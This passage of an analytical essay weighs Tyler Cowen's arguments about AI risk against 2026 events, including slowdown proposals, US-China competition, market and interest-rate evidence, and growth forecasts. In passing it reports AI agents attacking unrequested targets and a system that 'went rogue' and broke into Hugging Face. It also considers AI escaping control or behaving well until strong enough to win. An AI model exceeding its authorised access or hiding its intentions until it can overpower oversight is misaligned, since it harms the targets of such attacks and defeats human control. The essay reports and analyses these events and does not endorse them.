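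The limit also depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be. If the Chinese risk were 60 per cent instead of 75, a pause that lowered the American risk to 40 per cent would be worthwhile up to a 50 per cent chance of China coming first. If both countries' AI carried a 50 per cent risk, the same pause would be worthwhile however it affected the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more than they demonstrate it. He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why anyone assumes that the US government would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. Stein-Perlman gave Alexander a different reason for wanting the leading labs to be in the West. He mainly wanted a few labs on friendly terms to be able to coordinate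 near the end, when racing would be most dangerous.

The calculation assumes that America pauses alone and that the pause makes its AI safer. If the pause made American AI riskier by creating a compute overhang, it wouldn't be justified, whatever America's chance of winning the race. If China paused too, the risk could fall whichever country won. Cowen thinks an agreement to pause together is out of reach, but Alexander points out that this is no reason not to seek one, since America could negotiate and then sign only if enough other countries did.

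### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI progress but not a halt to training. His reasons were that AI had become much better at building its successors since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

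Amodei agrees with Cowen about 2023. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. (The few alignment researchers Alexander asked in 2023 told him GPT-4 was keeping them busy enough.) But Amodei thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, Cowen's prediction that a delay would accomplish very little was sound for 2023 but does not hold in general.

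Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised evaluators with the same access (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk also responded favourably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). More than 1,350 employees of frontier labs signed a statement calling for an international effort on the tools that pacing would need (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Their support weakens Cowen's prediction of a talent drain. At least one researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic that month because he thought the companies were racing (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). But employees who signed the statement might still leave during a long pause if a foreign lab offered them work.

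Cowen's suspicion about incumbents has more support. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the proposal may be sincere but thinks it would also help the leading labs strategically. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, considers that an advantage. He argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power, so if the leaders stopped alone, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He reports that Alexander also opposes stopping unilaterally.

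*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. Such standards would partly answer Cowen's question about when work could resume, but somebody would still have to decide whether a company had met them. Cowen worried about what would happen when politicians made that decision.

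Cowen was right that a voluntary slowdown would soon involve politicians. Within days of Amodei's essay, President Trump was arguing against a slowdown in many social media posts, which Leavy (2026) praised in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But Cowen had expected politicians to prolong a pause, and Trump opposed having one at all. Amodei's plan still needed the government. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult without its support, and by December he was proposing principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed these principles one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

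A compulsory pause would need to be enforced. When Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for a pause in frontier training, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Alexander had thought in 2023 that such fears were misplaced, because global treaties usually just go unsigned or don't work.

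The evidence on China is mixed. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. An analysis it cites puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to the news site The Decoder. This gap suggests that America could slow down somewhat without falling behind, which weakens Cowen's case. Yet Chinese labs remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres. If they are only months behind, the year or two that Amodei wants is longer than America's lead.

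To widen America's lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei is trying to hold China back while accepting that its cooperation will eventually be needed. Export controls make it safer for America to slow down alone, but they also give Beijing a reason not to join. Smith thinks China's leaders have to become properly frightened of AI themselves, which would give them a motive to slow down that doesn't depend on trusting Washington.

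Supporters of a slowdown share some of Cowen's doubts about international agreement. Amodei proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible", and mentions "the challenges of verifying compliance". Sloan also expected international coordination to be a challenge. Unlike Cowen, they think governments should try, and Pachocki wants governments to make it a top priority. Cowen's prediction for Israel and Japan remains untested, because America never stopped and its allies never had to decide whether to continue without it.

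## What markets and growth say about AI risk

Cowen has a low opinion of forecasts, but he trusts market prices. He argues that if AI were at all likely to end in catastrophe, some people would bet on it and prices would move. In January 2023, two months before the March essay, he recommended a post by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). They had used interest rates to judge how soon investors expected advanced AI.

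In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk on EconTalk, an economics podcast. According to the show's summary, which he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people who believe AI will destroy mankind need a more convincing case. He also thinks they are too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

### Betting on disaster

By October 2024, Cowen wanted people who feared AI doom to show it in their investments. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he asked why effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI, were not "short the market", meaning holding investments that gain when prices fall. He listed ten of their usual answers, including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!", and called them "first-order wrong". He also thought market prices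 gave predictions of doom "zero support".

Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, after an OpenAI system went rogue and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), he asked worried people to estimate the extra cybersecurity costs, explain their method, and list what they had shorted. Alexander had earlier made a similar demand of Cowen, asking him for a probability.

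The writer Tom Chivers replied that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, so shorting would be a terrible idea. He also saw some risk that AI would kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays out only in a crash. Cowen thinks most disaster scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the owner could cash in before everyone dies.

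Others objected that AI would control all infrastructure before anybody worried. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replied that the objectors were already worried, and asked why the evidence that had convinced them would never convince investors. This is a good reply to anyone who says the evidence is accumulating in public. It is less effective against someone who expects an AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, because then the most persuasive evidence would come too late to trade on.

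Someone could sincerely fear AI and still decide against buying puts. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $50 in a crash. If that price just covers the seller's expected loss, the seller is assuming a 2 per cent chance of a crash each year. A buyer who accepts that figure, and adds half a percentage point for an AI disaster that hits while money is still useful, expects to get back 2.5 per cent of $50, or $1.25. Cowen is right that such a put is worth buying, but the gain disappears if sellers charge a third more than they expect to pay out, and people often do pay extra for insurance.

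Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gives a simpler reason why people worried about AI don't short the market. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful, and that this has a real chance of killing everyone. The second belief drives their policy proposals, but the first, which optimists share, matters more for investing. People in AI safety have therefore mostly advised Yglesias to buy, starting with shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. In his view, investors who think AI is a bubble are the ones who really disagree with them.

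The arithmetic supports him over a wide range of beliefs. If AI has a 90 per cent chance of doubling the value of shares and a 10 per cent chance of making them worthless, their expected value is 1.8 times their present price. It falls below the present price only if the chance of ruin is above 50 per cent. Cowen's challenge is therefore hardest for people who think doom is close to certain, and they are a minority of those who worry.

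Cowen also dismisses purchases as easy bets, since shares earn a normal return even if the buyer is wrong about AI. That is true of an index fund, but Yglesias knows safety people who recommend out-of-the-money calls. These are risky bets on the first half of their view, because they pay only if the market rises a long way and otherwise expire worthless. Yglesias still finds it "a little embarrassing" that the view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

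Cowen told Marginal Revolution readers to "Pick your market prices!" and suggested some himself. Large cybersecurity firms lost 8 to 10 per cent of their combined value in the days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, but recovered most of it by early September. He suggested that the fall would have been bigger if AI were about to do something terrible. In Marginal Revolution's *How are the market valuations for the U.S* (2026), he reported that shares in American insurers had risen 12 to 14 per cent since May, against 7 per cent for the S&P 500.

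The share prices of security firms and insurers are not good measures of existential risk. Better hackers make old defences less valuable but increase demand for new ones, so shares in security firms could move either way. Insurers would suffer from a run of expensive attacks, but they would face no claims after extinction. Cowen found a more useful figure in a forecast by the reinsurer Munich Re that the cyber-insurance market would grow from nearly $15 billion to about $28 billion by 2030, or roughly 13 per cent a year. He granted that the forecast could be read pessimistically, with costs continuing to compound until the economy collapses.

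### What interest rates can reveal

Share prices have a further drawback. Safe AI would raise profits and deadly AI would end them, so the two expectations pull in opposite directions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. The standard formula is

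r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. The preference factor γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, no extinction risk, growth of 2 per cent and a factor of 1, the rate is 3 per cent.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", Fortune (2026) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In this formula, a 10 per cent risk over ten years, or about 1 per cent a year, would raise the interest rate from 3 per cent to about 4.

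Expected growth affects the interest rate much more than extinction risk does. If investors expected growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2, the rate would rise by eight points, to 11 per cent. The risk of extinction within a decade would have to exceed 50 per cent to raise the rate as much. Chow and colleagues used a more extreme case, growth of 30 per cent a year, which gives a rate of 31 per cent.

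They also used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries to test the link between growth and interest rates, and found that real rates were higher where expected growth was higher. But when they first wrote, in January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

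Those low rates were decent evidence that investors did not expect an explosion of growth. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because a one-point change could easily come from government borrowing or a shift in saving habits. Even a moderate chance of very fast growth would be hard to detect. If investors gave 10 per cent growth a one-in-five chance and otherwise expected 2 per cent, the ten-year rate would rise by only a little over one point under the more exact version of the formula, because people value savings most if growth stays slow and they end up poorer.

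Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor save as a precaution. If the future is as uncertain as Cowen says, that saving could hide the signal he is looking for. The theory is also unsettled, and two models by the same economist give different results. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In his newer paper, which Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 per cent to 11 per cent.

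Traders may also be unable to correct prices that understate the risk of extinction. A trader who spots an undervalued company can wait for its profits, but one who foresees extinction gains from betting against bonds only if other investors come to agree before it happens. That trader could instead borrow and spend the money now, but no one person can borrow enough to move the world's interest rates. Prices could therefore reflect what most investors believe about extinction, even though profits and losses haven't tested that belief as they usually would.

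### Why Cowen expects a slow take-off

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, made a modest forecast that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which he called "very much a guess". His doubts concern the rest of the economy, and he said the forecast did not come from pessimism about the models. According to the Cato Institute, by 2026 he had signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

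One reason is that inefficient sectors tend to grow as a share of the economy. When factories become more productive, their goods get cheaper, while teaching and nursing still require about as many hours as before and so take up a larger share of spending. Many of these slow sectors are run or subsidised by government, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. He suggests that doubters sit in on a university faculty senate meeting.

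Human bottlenecks also matter more as AI improves. Cowen imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs while the FDA approves them no faster. If finding a drug takes three years and testing and approval take nine, making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process from 12 years to 9.3, and even instant discovery would leave nine. In some kinds of work, the weakest member of a team determines the result, and Cowen expects that member to increasingly be a human.

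He also notes that electricity arguably took 40 years to spread, and that American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent through enormous changes in technology. He admits he can't fully explain this steadiness, but thinks anyone who predicts a very different rate should be able to explain it first.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen forecast in May 2026 that AI would raise annual growth from 2 per cent to 2.5. Cowen thinks this increase could keep the national debt manageable. After 20 years, it would make the economy about 10 per cent larger than it would be with 2 per cent growth. Growth of 10 per cent would make it about four and a half times as large.

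Cowen estimates that government, education, health care and nonprofits, which together make up 40 to 50 per cent of American GDP, will be very slow to adjust. But that alone doesn't explain a growth forecast as low as 2.5 per cent. If half the economy keeps growing at 2 per cent, the other half needs to grow at only 3 per cent to reach that total. His forecast therefore implies that AI will add just one point even in the sectors that adopt it readily, and bottlenecks inside those sectors must explain most of the low figure.

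Other economists who take bottlenecks seriously expect faster growth than Cowen does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening but that growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal article, compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that people still do. Those tasks could delay fast growth for decades, but if AI eventually automates nearly all of them, growth might exceed 5 per cent. Cowen's half-point estimate may be right for the 2020s but much too low for the 2040s.

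### Power without fast growth

Mowshowitz thinks Cowen's expectations contradict each other. Cowen expects AI to sustain American hegemony, yet he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that decades of 10 per cent growth were implausible. Mowshowitz asks how AI could be strong enough to secure world leadership but too weak to produce such growth. He also notes that China has grown at about 9 per cent a year since 1978, so rapid growth can last for decades, at least in a country that is catching up.

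The two expectations are compatible if AI's advantages are concentrated in a few fields. The atomic bomb transformed the balance of power without greatly changing economic growth. An AI that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer networks or designs better weapons could have a similar effect while hospitals and universities changed little. Weapons laboratories don't face the delays of drug approval. The armed forces are part of the government sector that Cowen criticizes as slow, but a small unit with access to the best models might be enough to gain a military advantage. Scientific leadership could also come well before its effects on economic output, for the reasons Moll and Imas give.

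This answers Mowshowitz, but it weakens Cowen's use of markets and growth as evidence about danger. If AI can give one country military superiority while growth stays at 2.5 per cent, it could also do terrible harm while the economy looks normal. A system able to defeat a rival's defences would be dangerous if a criminal used it or if it escaped control. The period of steady American growth that Cowen cites includes two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons.

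In an August 2026 column for The Free Press, Cowen separated AI's progress from the markets even further. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance, he answered, "Not much." He accepted that AI shares might be in a bubble and that one or more of the big companies might go bankrupt. Situational Awareness, the AI-focused hedge fund Aschenbrenner founded, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, but Cowen was not especially worried. Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and he expects the foundations of AI to survive a crash too.

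That is plausible, and it means a collapse in AI shares would be poor evidence that the technology had stalled. The column also doesn't rule out a slowdown. Cowen thinks the logic of AI will do most to set the pace, but he allows that the exact speed will depend on economic and political circumstances, which supporters of a slowdown want to change.
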